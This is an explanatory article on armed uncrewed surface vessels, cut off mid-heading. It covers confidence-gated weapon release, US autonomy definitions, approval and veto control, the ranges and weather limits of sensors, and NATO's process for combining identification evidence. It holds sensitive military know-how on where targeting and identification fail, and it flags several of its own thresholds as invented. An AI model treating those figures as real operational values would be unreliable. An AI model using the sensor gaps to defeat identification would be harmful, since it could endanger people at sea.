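# Confidence-gated weapon release on uncrewed surface vessels: sensor thresholds, identification and human override

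## Armed uncrewed vessels and the steps from detection to firing

An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that operates on the surface of the water with nobody aboard. A person elsewhere may steer it by radio or satellite link, its own software may steer it, or the two may share control. Most USVs are unarmed and do work such as mapping the seabed or recording the weather. A smaller group carries guns, missiles or explosives, and some of those vessels have software that can find another vessel, follow it and point a weapon at it. Whether the weapon then fires can depend on a confidence gate, a rule that permits the next step towards firing only if the sensor data are good enough and the system's confidence is high enough. Confidence here means the probability the system assigns to having identified an object correctly.

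Germany sent remote-controlled boats against British warships in the First World War, and navies later used uncrewed craft as gunnery targets and minesweepers. Armed USVs now come in three main kinds, which differ in what happens at the moment of firing.

An explosive boat is itself the munition, so the key decision is whether to begin its final run at a ship. These boats are small, fast and expendable. Russia's Oduvanchik, unveiled in December 2023, reportedly carries up to 600 kg of explosives at 80 km/h and has a range of 200 km.

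Small gun and missile boats are meant to return and fire again. Turkey's ULAQ carries four light Cirit missiles and two heavier UMTAS missiles. The Indian Navy plans to buy twelve fast patrol boats, each armed with a 12.7 mm machine gun. Patrol work puts vessels like these among ferries, yachts and fishing boats, so one boat may have to judge many harmless contacts for every hostile one.

Large missile carriers are ships meant to serve as an extra magazine for a crewed fleet. Their missiles can fly well beyond the ship's sensor horizon, so the target data, and probably the order to fire, would come from elsewhere. Navies are still working out what they want from bigger uncrewed ships. In 2020 the US Navy ordered a prototype of about 500 tons, part of a medium class intended for reconnaissance and electronic warfare. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reports that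 the service's second-ranking officer was making the case for medium vessels as one of them left on its first deployment.

Navies arm these vessels partly to keep sailors out of danger and partly to save money. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that rescuing the two-person crew of a US F-15E that went down over Iran in April 2026 took 155 aircraft. A navy that loses a USV has no crew to rescue. Cheap boats can also restrict the movements of an expensive fleet. Ukraine's attack on the Sevastopol naval base in October 2022 did little damage to the two warships it hit, but within weeks most of Russia's strongest ships in that war were staying in port.

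### One contact, eight steps

In a hypothetical case, a small USV with a gun guards the approach to a naval anchorage at night. Detection occurs when its radar picks up an echo 8 km away that stands out from the waves. The software uses repeated echoes to build a track, a running estimate of one object's position, course and speed. The track shows the object heading for the anchorage at 30 knots. Classification sorts the object into a broad type. Its speed rules out a buoy or a sailing yacht, and a thermal camera shows a small motor boat.

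Identification is harder, because many different people own small motor boats, and this one might belong to a hostile navy, a smuggler or a harbour pilot. Before anyone may fire, the rules require positive identification, which is a finding, to the certainty those rules set, that the object is a lawful target. The next step is to decide whether to use a weapon against this boat now, given what lies behind it in the line of fire. Someone with the authority then approves the shot, the gun fires, and the sensors assess the result, such as whether the boat has stopped, turned away or kept coming.

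"Engagement" refers only to the part of this chain from the decision to fire until the weapon takes effect. Militaries divide the chain in different ways, and several steps may run at once on a real vessel. Software can carry out more of the chain than people tend to assume.

| Step | What software can do | What a gate at this point could require |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | All of it, routinely | A signal strong enough to start a track |
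| Track | All of it | Recent, unbroken sensor reports |
| Classify | Most of it, with more errors at long range or in bad weather | Confidence in the type of object above a set figure |
| Identify | Part of it; lawful status can depend on conduct and intelligence that the sensors do not capture | Higher confidence, agreement between sensors, or a person's confirmation |
| Decide | Technically possible | A target inside the permitted area and time, or a person's choice |
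| Authorise | Apply a permission that a person gave earlier | A valid authorisation that has not expired |
| Fire | All of it, including the timing | A clear line of fire and a weapon in a safe state |
| Assess | Part of it | A fresh identification before any second shot |

Suppose the gate between identifying and deciding is set at 0.95 (an invented figure), and the software puts the probability that the boat is hostile at 0.91. The gate stays shut, and the USV can keep tracking the boat, move for a better view or ask its operator. If a clearer picture raises the probability to 0.97, the gate opens and the system may go on to the next step, but every later condition must still hold before the gun can fire. The 0.97 is also the system's own estimate, so it is only as reliable as the system's record of being right when it reports that figure.

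### What makes a weapon autonomous

The step that settles how a military labels the weapon is the decision. States have no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, and much of the public debate borrows the US military's terms. Those come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States. Its glossary has three definitions that matter here:

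- An autonomous weapon system, after somebody has switched it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has malfunctioned.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

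A system counts as semi-autonomous as long as a person selects the target. Its software may acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose the moment to fire and guide the weapon in. Nearly the whole chain in the table can thus run by machine.

It is less clear how narrowly the person must choose the target. A specific target group can be "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels", but a general class of target, or a particular model, does not qualify. So an operator could choose the four boats now leaving a certain harbour but could not tell the system to attack any fast attack craft it meets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in an online law and policy journal, identifies a gap in this distinction. In its example, a commander sends a drone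 swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. The problem would be worse for a flotilla that scattered among fishing vessels.

Journalists and academics more often speak of humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons respectively. The match is useful, but the phrases are not official. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 glossary does not use it either. The phrases also suggest three separate categories, whereas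 the directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon.

These definitions may soon change or may have changed already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the defense secretary's newer title) 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline in early September. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" timetable, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No revised text has appeared in public sources, though one may exist, so the January 2023 wording is the latest anyone can quote with confidence.

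### Approval control and veto control

Under approval control, the weapon fires only if a person authorises it. The guard boat from the earlier example sends its operator a picture of the approaching craft with its proposed identification. It then waits for authorisation and does not fire if the operator never responds.

Under veto control, the weapon fires unless a person stops it in time. Facing a fast attack, the same boat alerts its operator 15 seconds (again an invented figure) before it opens fire. An operator who recognises the target as the harbour pilot's launch has those 15 seconds to cancel.

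If the operator is distracted, the display freezes or the link is lost, so that vessel and operator can no longer exchange messages, the gun therefore does not fire under approval control but is free to fire under veto control. The exception under veto control is a lost link when the designers have added a rule that the gun must hold fire whenever the link is down.

Approval control corresponds only roughly to the directive's semi-autonomous category, and veto control to its operator-supervised one, because selecting a target and authorising a shot can be separate acts. An operator may select a boat at 6 km and leave the timing to the software, which fires three minutes later, after the boat has turned away or begun to signal surrender. A person selected the target, but whether anyone approved that shot depends on what the operator could still see and stop. An override, meaning a person's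 action that stops or reverses what the system is doing, is therefore worth having under approval control too.

The same equipment can run under veto control or approval control, so a description of what a weapon can do does not establish how its owner runs it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", which is veto control. Yet in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which is approval control.

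### Steering, aiming and deciding to fire

People use "autonomous" for a vessel that steers itself, for a weapon that aims itself and for a weapon that decides by itself to fire. A vessel can have any one of these abilities without the others.

Self-steering is the most familiar form of autonomy, and it need not involve weapons. In January 2022 the Japanese ferry *Soleil* made a 240 km voyage under its own control, at up to 26 knots. An armed ship with the same capability could steer itself across an ocean while carrying missiles that only a person can launch.

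Automatic aiming keeps a gun on a moving target from a rolling deck, or steers a missile after launch. A person may still have chosen the target and given the order to fire. "Fire and forget" missiles home in without further help, but the Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if the way they are used makes it likely that the seeker will find only targets an operator selected.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing them. This doesn't require recent AI. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The vessel doesn't have to be autonomous either, so a boat under full remote control would carry an autonomous weapon if its gun selected and fired on targets by itself.

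The software that selects targets need not be on the vessel either. CSIS proposes that the policy's definition cover any software that can select and engage targets, including a command system that assigns targets to many drones at once. This matters for large missile carriers because a computer on another ship may well choose their targets.

### What the public record leaves out

No public source gives the firing threshold of an armed USV in service. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but gives no figures. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not as avoiding all risk by never engaging. The policy therefore accepts some rate of error that the public does not know.

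The Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons go through its review of autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

Sources disagree about the autonomy of weapons already in use. After a 2021 UN report on the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked people without an operator's control, which its maker, STM, disputes. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence and other reports that Russia's V2U drone can find, choose and attack targets with no operator. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous but also writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform. Manufacturers also have reason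 to use whichever label sells. A claim about how a particular vessel controls its weapon is therefore only as reliable as its source, and a demonstration video is weak evidence of how a navy would operate the same boat in war.

"Shoot-lock" is an informal word for any hardware or software block that keeps a weapon from firing until certain conditions are met. Engineers usually call it an interlock or a fire inhibit, which are the terms to look for in technical documents.

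## What a vessel's sensors can establish, and at what range

A confidence gate can use only the information the sensors provide. In the earlier example, the guard boat's radar and thermal camera could show that a small motor boat was approaching, but not who owned it.

Military boats usually carry several sensors because each fails in different conditions. Taylor (2026), in the trade magazine *Military Embedded Systems*, describes a USV with marine radar, day and infrared cameras, and software that merges their data, all intended for shooting down drones. Smaller boats are getting similar equipment. MarineLink's *Tocaro Blue Embeds Processing Software into Metal Shark HSMUSVs* (2025) reports on a 21-foot military craft whose software will detect and classify objects from radar data.

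### Radar

Radar finds an object's distance by timing the echoes of radio pulses, and its bearing from the direction of the antenna. Repeated echoes give the object's course and speed, day and night. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the two usual types of radar in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*. X-band radar (8–12 GHz) can separate objects 1 to 15 m apart in distance and 0.5 to 1 degree apart in bearing. S-band radar (2–4 GHz) is coarser, at 10 to 30 m and 1 to 2.3 degrees, but works better in bad weather.

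A radar beam one degree wide spans 140 m at a range of 8 km. An 8 m boat fills only a small part of that width, and two boats running side by side can appear as one. Radar can therefore establish that something is there and how it is moving, but it shows very little of a small boat's shape. The strength of the echo gives some indication of size.

Waves also reflect radar, and these unwanted echoes, called sea clutter, can hide a small boat. *Data-Driven Likelihood-Ratio Construction for Radar Detection via Bernstein Induction Operators* (2026) added artificial target echoes to scans of real sea clutter. When the target's echo was steady but only a quarter as strong as the clutter, the three best detection methods found it 13 to 18% of the time. Repeated scans provide more chances to detect a boat, but detecting it in only about one scan in six leaves many gaps in its track.

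Echoes also fade when the pulse reaches the boat by two routes, one direct and one off the water, and the two partly cancel. Most radar software then discards any echo below a set strength. In *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System*, Herrmann, García-Fernández and colleagues (2025) tried to recover weak echoes with a shore radar over the Trondheim Fjord in Norway. They tracked ferries and cargo ships in the usual way and searched the raw data for weaker targets. Their software also blanked out the land and a margin around it, which could hide a boat close to a quay. The radar stood on a fixed site slightly above the shore. A small USV's antenna is lower and moves with the hull, so its horizon is closer and waves can hide a low boat.

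### Day and infrared cameras

A day camera is the best sensor on board for reading a flag or a painted name, or for seeing what people on deck are doing. It records reflected light, so it needs light and clear air. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes field trials of a small autonomous boat that collected floating bottles. The boat's camera software missed bottles mostly at long range, in low contrast or when sun glare overloaded the sensor.

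A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works in the dark. Its images are coarser than a visible-light camera's, typically 640 by 512 pixels according to Liu and colleagues, and a name painted on a hull barely shows if the paint and hull are at the same temperature. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), a study of road vehicles, explains that fog scatters visible light and absorbs part of the infrared, so visible and thermal images both lose contrast.

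Spray on the lens can obscure a camera's view. *USVTrack* (2025), a set of recordings from a boat on inland waterways, includes a scene in which water droplets block the camera while the radar still detects the boat ahead.

### Laser imaging, radio receivers and AIS

Lidar, a laser sensor, times pulses of light to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, accurate to about 2 cm in distance. It can measure a hull's length and outline directly. *Near-Range Environmental Perception for Inland Waterway Vessels* (2024) describes lidar as the usual sensor for detailed detection close to a vessel and notes that heavy rain, fog and snow limit it.

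Detection gets worse with distance, even within 200 m. In the simulations of *MMUSV-Sim* (2026), detection with one USV's lidar had an average precision of 81 out of 100 for vessels within 50 m and 51 for those 150 to 200 m away. Average precision combines how many vessels the software finds with how many of its detections are right. When several USVs pooled their raw lidar data, average precision at 150 to 200 m rose to about 80.

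Lasers built to inspect a single target are meant for longer ranges. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported on an older US Navy project for a robotic helicopter that measured small boats by laser and compared their dimensions with stored templates. The helicopter then sent a three-dimensional picture to human operators for analysis.

Radio-emission receivers detect other vessels' radars and radios without transmitting anything themselves. They measure a signal's direction, frequency and pulse pattern, and software compares the pattern with a library of known transmitters. A match with a military radar is strong evidence about the type of ship carrying it, but a match with a common commercial set is weak evidence because fishing boats, yachts and patrol craft may all carry the same model. A single receiver gives a bearing but no distance, and no receiver can detect a boat that keeps its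 transmitters off.

The automatic identification system (AIS) is the only one of these sources that supplies a name. Ships use it to broadcast their identity, dimensions, position, course and speed by radio. The position is usually accurate to about 10 m, and weather hardly affects it. But the information comes from the ship itself, and Liu and colleagues list false signals and switched-off transmitters among the system's weaknesses. International rules require AIS on larger merchant ships but exempt warships, and many small boats have no transmitter.

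AIS data is therefore a better reason to hold fire than to open fire. If the approaching boat broadcasts the name of the pilot's launch and its reported position matches the radar track, the system has good reason to pause and request confirmation. A missing AIS signal proves very little, because a fisherman's skiff may not broadcast one either.

### The detail needed to detect, recognise and identify

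How far away a camera is useful depends on the question. John Johnson, a US Army scientist, published the classic measurements in 1958. Johnson moved a target until an observer could only just perform a task, then put a chart of black and white bars in its place and found the finest bars the observer could make out. One black bar and one white bar make a line pair. Burgener (2021), in *A Survey and Comparison of Various Optical Performance Metrics*, gives the number of line pairs that must fit across the target for a 50% chance of success:

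- Detection takes 1.0. The object has a reasonable chance of being the thing sought.
- Recognition takes 4.0. The observer can name the object's class, such as a motor boat as opposed to a sailing yacht.
- Identification takes 6.4. The observer can name the type within the class, such as a particular model of patrol boat.

Identification in Johnson's sense falls well short of positive identification, because a navy and a smuggler can own the same model of boat.

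A line pair needs at least two pixels, so the criteria can be converted into range. The range is the target's critical dimension (the size that matters for telling it apart) divided by the angle that the required pixels cover. Suppose that the critical dimension is 2 m and that each pixel covers 50 microradians, or 5 cm at 1 km (both figures are invented). Detection needs two pixels, which cover 0.0001 radians, so the range is 2 m divided by 0.0001, or 20 km.

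| Task | Line pairs | Pixels across the target | Range for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 2 | 20 km |
| Recognition | 4.0 | 8 | 5 km |
| Identification | 6.4 | 12.8 | 3.1 km |

A camera 3 m above the water cannot see a target 2 m high at 20 km, because the curve of the Earth hides it. The distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 3.57 times the square root of the viewer's height in metres, which puts the camera's horizon at 6.2 km. The target's height adds another 5 km, so its top drops out of sight at about 11 km, or slightly farther because air bends light. The whole hull is visible only within 6.2 km, and only if no wave blocks the view.

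A 50% chance is also a poor basis for firing a weapon. Burgener reproduces a formula that a US Army laboratory used in 1975 to extend Johnson's results to other probabilities. If *x* is the number of line pairs on the target divided by the number needed for a 50% chance, then

P = *x*^E / (1 + *x*^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7*x*.

At 5 km, where the chance of recognition is 50%, the chance of identification is about 19%. For a 95% chance of identification, the hypothetical boat would have to come within roughly 1.5 km, half the distance in the table.

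Even these ranges assume a steady camera. If the deck rolls at 5 degrees a second and each exposure lasts a hundredth of a second (both figures are again invented), an unstabilised image smears across about 17 pixels. Identification needs only 13 pixels across the target, so the smear would wipe out the detail. A stabilised mount can remove most of this motion, but it has limits in a rough sea.

Counting pixels ignores contrast, which is a bigger omission, so it takes no account of haze or of a grey hull against grey water. Burgener explains that this was reasonable for early equipment, whose resolution was so low that nothing else mattered much. Modern cameras have plenty of pixels, and low contrast limits them before resolution does.

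Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, called the Johnson criteria "fundamentally flawed". Johnson's method scores a camera by the finest pattern an observer can just make out, regardless of how well it shows anything coarser. Two cameras that resolve the same finest bars get the same score, even if one shows the hull and cabin much more faintly. The replacement, the targeting task performance metric, divides the target's contrast by the least contrast an observer needs at each level of detail, takes the square root of each ratio and adds up the results. The experiments behind it also used trained observers, and the model corrected for lucky guesses.

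Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, add that later models accounted for weather, scene content and the placement of objects, but they found little testing of how much observers differ. The table is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate for a person looking at a screen.

Software also limits identification range, partly because it often shrinks the picture before analysing it. *WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 ship detectors on pictures 1,920 or 2,560 pixels wide, but reduced the pictures to 640 by 640 for many of them. One detector's score on small ships rose from 3.7 to 34.5 when the input grew to 1,333 by 800. In the invented example, shrinking a 2,560-pixel picture to 640 would cut the identification range from 3.1 km to about 800 m. Designers can avoid this loss by cropping the picture around a radar contact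 and analysing that area at full resolution, but only if the radar has detected the vessel.

### Measured performance in bad weather

Haze can ruin detection well before a vessel is close enough to identify. In *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions*, Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026) rendered the same shipping scenes in simulated haze of varying thickness and tested a detector trained on real images of Singapore waters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector scored 0.695 at 4,000 m visibility, 0.466 at 1,000 m, 0.156 at 500 m and 0.078 at 300 m.

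An object's contrast falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is by convention the distance at which only 2% of it remains. In a visibility of 4 km, which counts as good enough for normal navigation in the study's table of restrictions, the boat in the worked example would keep about 5% of its contrast at 3.1 km. The camera would have enough pixels on the target at that range, but they would show almost no contrast.

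Software can remove some haze from a picture. The best of the six methods in the study raised the score at 500 m from 0.156 to 0.451, while another slightly lowered it at 300 and 400 m. The best method fills in missing parts of the picture partly from patterns it learned elsewhere, so a restored detail may be a plausible guess. Such guesses are tolerable for noticing a ship, but much less so for deciding whether an object on its deck is a gun.

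Results from real pictures seem more encouraging. Liang and colleagues collected 100,576 pictures from a supply vessel off Zhoushan, China, over three months. Their best detector scored 71.9 out of 100 in normal conditions, 72.9 in fog, 72.9 in low light, 70.7 in glare and 65.5 in rain. The score varied far more with how large a ship looked in the picture than with the weather. It was 88.4 for ships that looked large and 56.7 for those that looked small.

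The two results conflict less than they appear to. Liang and colleagues discarded severely blurred pictures, and people could label only the ships they could see, so a ship completely hidden by fog never counted as a miss. They also discarded pictures without ships, which removed empty seas where the software might have mistaken a breaking wave for a boat. Their figures therefore measure performance on pictures that were already fairly usable. The software also only had to find ships, because the team labelled every vessel "ship", partly because the many small ones showed too little detail for people to tell their types reliably.

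*YOLO-SEA* (2025) adds artificial rain, fog and darkness to ordinary photographs because good test images of severe weather are scarce. *Multi-Type Ship Detection in Complex Marine Backgrounds Using an Enhanced YOLO-Based Network* (2026) shows failures in darkness, glare and dense fog. In one dark scene, its detector's confidence was high for large cargo ships but only 0.72 for a small boat. A gate set at 0.95, as in the earlier example, would block weapon release at that score, which is the safe way to fail.

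Thermal cameras have the same trouble with small objects. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that used thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters. In those images, 63% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The winning entry scored 0.827, against 0.631 for the organisers' basic detector. But it combined six models and needed about 100 seconds per image, in which time a boat at 30 knots covers 1.5 km. The basic detector processed about 32 images a second. The winning entry had also trained on the unlabelled test images, an advantage no system has at sea.

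Trials of whole vessels are rarer than tests on images, and the best public figures are a few years old. Valenti (2024), in *Stormy seas*, reports on a US Navy exercise in which four large USVs travelled 46,651 nautical miles and the crews aboard intervened 157 times. The Navy attributed more than two-thirds of the interventions to communications equipment or convenience. Of the other 48, 17 concerned sensing and perception, and these depended heavily on the weather. According to Valenti, many industry experts said the software still had difficulty telling whitecaps from real obstacles. A small armed USV would probably do worse with the same equipment, because the ships in the exercise were far bigger than a patrol boat and had sensors higher above the spray.

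### Sensor quality as a condition for firing

Because performance varies this much, a gate needs to check the state of the sensor data as well as the system's confidence. The most basic check is track accuracy. Tracking software stores an estimated error with each position, and that error grows between reports. If a boat can change its velocity by 2 m/s every second (an invented figure), its true position can differ from the predicted one by 4 m after 2 seconds, 25 m after 5 seconds and 100 m after 10, because the error grows with the square of the time.

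If a fishing boat lies within those 100 m, the next echo may come from it. The software could attach that echo to the old track and misidentify the harmless boat as the hostile one. A gate can guard against this with separate limits on the estimated error and the age of the last report. The age limit is needed because the error estimate depends on an assumption about how sharply the target can turn, and that assumption may be wrong.

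The software also checks the track against each new report. If it predicted a distance of 2,000 m with an expected error of 20 m and the radar gives 2,060 m, the gap is three times the expected error. One such gap may be chance, but several in a row suggest that the target is manoeuvring in a way the software did not allow for, or that the echoes come from something else.

Agreement between sensors is a stronger check, though its value depends on which measurements the designers compare. Cameras measure bearing well but distance poorly. *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (2025) found in drone trials off Abu Dhabi that a one-pixel error moved a boat's estimated position by tens of metres, and that small timing errors between the camera and the drone's tilt data scattered the estimates further. The geometry is worse from a low mast. For the invented camera 3 m up, a one-pixel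 error shifts the distance by about 17 m at 1 km and by more than 150 m at 3 km. A sensible gate would therefore require radar and camera to agree closely on bearing but only loosely on distance.

Software can also check whether a vessel moves like the kind of vessel it appears to be. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) evaluates this check as a defence against disguised USVs. Its tests used digital replays, and it leaves the effects of radar noise, broken tracks and cameras paired with the wrong radar contact to future work. Agreement between two sensors adds little evidence if the same problem can mislead both. Fog, for example, can hide a boat from the day camera and the thermal camera at once.

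Self-tests are the weakest of these checks. They typically confirm that a sensor has power, is at the right temperature and is sending data on time. A camera with dried salt on its lens can pass all of them, because its electronics still work even though its images are useless. The danger is greatest when a gate treats "nothing detected" as evidence that it is safe to fire. For example, if the rules require a clear line of fire, a camera in fog will show no ferry behind the target even if one is there.

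Measuring image quality helps, but the result can be misleading. Feng and colleagues used software to remove the haze from a scene with 1,300 m visibility, then applied a common haze measure, which put visibility near 3,000 m. Distant ships were still much harder to make out than in a real 3,000 m scene. A more direct test is whether the sensor can detect something that should be visible, such as a charted buoy or a ship whose AIS position agrees with the radar. On open water at night there may be no such object, so designers have to decide whether to block weapon release until one appears.

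## How sensor evidence becomes a positive identification

Clean sensor data alone does not establish what an approaching boat is or whether anyone may fire at it. The boat's type (a fast attack boat, for example), allegiance (enemy) and conduct (attacking) are separate findings. The boat must also be judged a lawful target before anyone fires, and that judgment depends on these findings and on the orders in force at the time.

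Recognising a vessel's model does not always establish who operates it, because several navies and coastguards may use the same patrol boat. Knowing who operates it does not always establish whether it may be attacked. An enemy's boat may have surrendered, which protects its crew from attack, and an ordinary fishing boat may be carrying out an attack.

An image classifier is software that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. It mainly helps identify a boat's type, because cameras record hull shape best. It can also help establish allegiance if the camera is close enough to read a flag or hull number, or if only one navy operates that type of boat. Conduct takes place over minutes, so the boat's track is usually better evidence of it than any single picture. Lawful status may depend on an order or an intelligence report that no sensor on the uncrewed vessel could detect.

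Under the US military's standing rules, the evidence needed depends on the reason for firing. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, describes two grounds for using force. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack its members without waiting for them to act, unless they are surrendering or are incapacitated by wounds or sickness. The basis for the attack then shifts "from conduct to status". Without such a declaration, units may use force in self-defence against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

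A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, including force used directly to obstruct a US mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Commanders have to judge it from all the facts and circumstances known to them at the time.

Identifying a declared enemy therefore depends mostly on the vessel's type and allegiance. In self-defence these may hardly matter, since a rubber dinghy can deliver a bomb. But a fast approach is ambiguous evidence of intent, because pilot boats also speed straight towards ships.

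Doing something and watching the response can reduce the doubt. The same handbook describes soldiers at a checkpoint using signs, loudspeakers, lasers and warning shots partly to learn what an approaching driver intends. A guard boat could hail the contact, shine a light or move aside to see whether the other boat follows. The handbook cautions that this method is harder away from a fixed checkpoint because soldiers cannot arrange the ground. Open water has the same drawback. A skipper may also fail to answer a radio call because the radio is switched off. The annex on maritime operations is classified, so the public text of the rules does not show how the US Navy applies them to small boats.

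### Reasonable certainty

The usual standard for positive identification is "reasonable certainty". In an instruction on collateral damage, the US military's Joint Staff (2009) defined the term as "the reasonable certainty" that an object of attack "is a legitimate military target" under the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Positive identification is the first of five questions that the instruction requires a commander to answer before engaging any target. According to an accompanying note, most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentified targets. The instruction exempts direct-fire surface weapons, such as a .50-calibre machine gun, from its formal damage estimate because the estimate would be impractical. That is the calibre planned for the Indian Navy's patrol boats. With such a gun, protecting bystanders would depend more on identification and a clear line of fire.

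The later, 2015 edition of the Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* redefined positive identification as an identification "derived from observation and analysis of target characteristics". The methods it lists include visual recognition, electronic receivers and friend-or-foe systems. Deciding whether the target is valid under the rules becomes a separate step, and a failure at either step stops the process. The instruction also calls for identification twice, during planning and again before the attack, and lets regional commands set their own procedures.

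The change matters for software because a program that matched a hull to a known class of warship, without settling the vessel's legal status, might achieve positive identification in the 2015 sense but would not in the 2009 sense. A manufacturer's claim of "positive identification" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which meaning the manufacturer intends. The 2009 meaning is safer for a gate just before firing, because the gate then cannot open on vessel type alone. The wording now in force may differ from both.

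None of these texts defines "reasonable" as a percentage. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law, notes that sources describe the required level of certainty slightly differently, sometimes depending on the decision. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, question the habit of treating the required certainty as one particular threshold. A designer who sets a gate at 0.95 has therefore chosen a number that the legal standard does not specify. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and the law has its own rule for cases of doubt.

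### The labels on a tracked vessel

NATO forces assign each track one of six standard identities so that everyone looking at the same picture uses the same words. The identity describes allegiance and threat, and a separate entry gives the type of vessel.

| Identity | Meaning | What might lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Someone has assessed the track, but the evidence supports no other label | A small motor boat at night with no transmissions |
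| Assumed friend | Probably friendly | A boat following a route assigned to friendly forces |
| Friend | Belongs to friendly forces | A correct coded reply to a friend-or-foe signal |
| Neutral | Supports neither side | A ferry on its timetable, seen by radar and camera |
| Suspect | Possibly hostile | A boat that switches off its transmitter and turns towards the anchorage |
| Hostile | Judged to belong to an opposing side or to pose a threat | A warship of a known enemy class, or a boat that has opened fire |

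Identification friend or foe (IFF) sends a coded radio signal, and friendly equipment returns a coded reply. Despite its name, it can confirm only friends. A contact that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a yacht without IFF equipment, or a friend whose equipment has broken.

A label also doesn't show how strong the evidence was. A track that is hostile with a probability of 0.96 looks the same on a display as one at 0.9999. In *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, Bodenmüller (2018) notes that a unit receiving only the final label over a data link cannot assess the evidence behind it. That would be a serious weakness for a missile carrier that depends on other ships for its targets. Bodenmüller, an engineer at Airbus, prefers that units exchange the underlying evidence and each draw their own conclusion.

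### How NATO's process combines evidence

NATO's standard method is in STANAG 4162, the *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), which a newer edition has since replaced. An early prototype by Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, used a draft of the standard to help identify aircraft. It recommended an identity and could explain the recommendation to the operator. Bodenmüller describes a later version that also handles ships and ground targets. In outline, it works like this:

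1. The software attaches each sensor report to a track.
2. It looks up how probable that report would be for each kind of object, using a table prepared beforehand. For a radio receiver, the table might give the chance of reporting a military radar when the ship is a warship and when it is a trawler.
3. It translates those figures into one set of classes that all the sensors share. A common set has six classes: own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each divided into civil and military.
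4. It multiplies the figures from different sources together and weights the result by how common each class should be in the area. The standard's term for that expectation is the force mix ratio.
5. It applies a table of losses, which gives the harm of choosing each label wrongly, and proposes the label with the lowest expected loss.

Because of the last step, the same evidence can produce different labels. Bodenmüller provides for separate loss tables in peace and in tension, and for a target that enters a self-defence zone. A boat might go from "suspect" to "hostile" because the alert level rose, even without new sensor data about it. If a gate tests only for the label "hostile", its result will change too.

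The process also looks for contradictions, such as one source making a class very likely while another makes it very unlikely, and shows them to the operator. An uncrewed vessel must alert someone elsewhere or treat the conflict as a reason to keep the gate shut.

Bodenmüller's treatment of AIS, the ship-to-ship identity broadcasts, shows how rough some inputs are. When no intelligence database is on board, the software reads the country code in a ship's radio identity number and looks up that country's allegiance. Owners often register ships in countries they have little other connection to, so the code is weak evidence of who controls the vessel. The broadcast is also easy to fake. If the data fail a plausibility check, the operator can discard them or mark the vessel as a spoofing target.

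Bodenmüller reports that the results met military operators' expectations but publishes no test figures, because the data are restricted. The public can therefore examine the method but cannot tell how often it is wrong.

### Working through one flag and two

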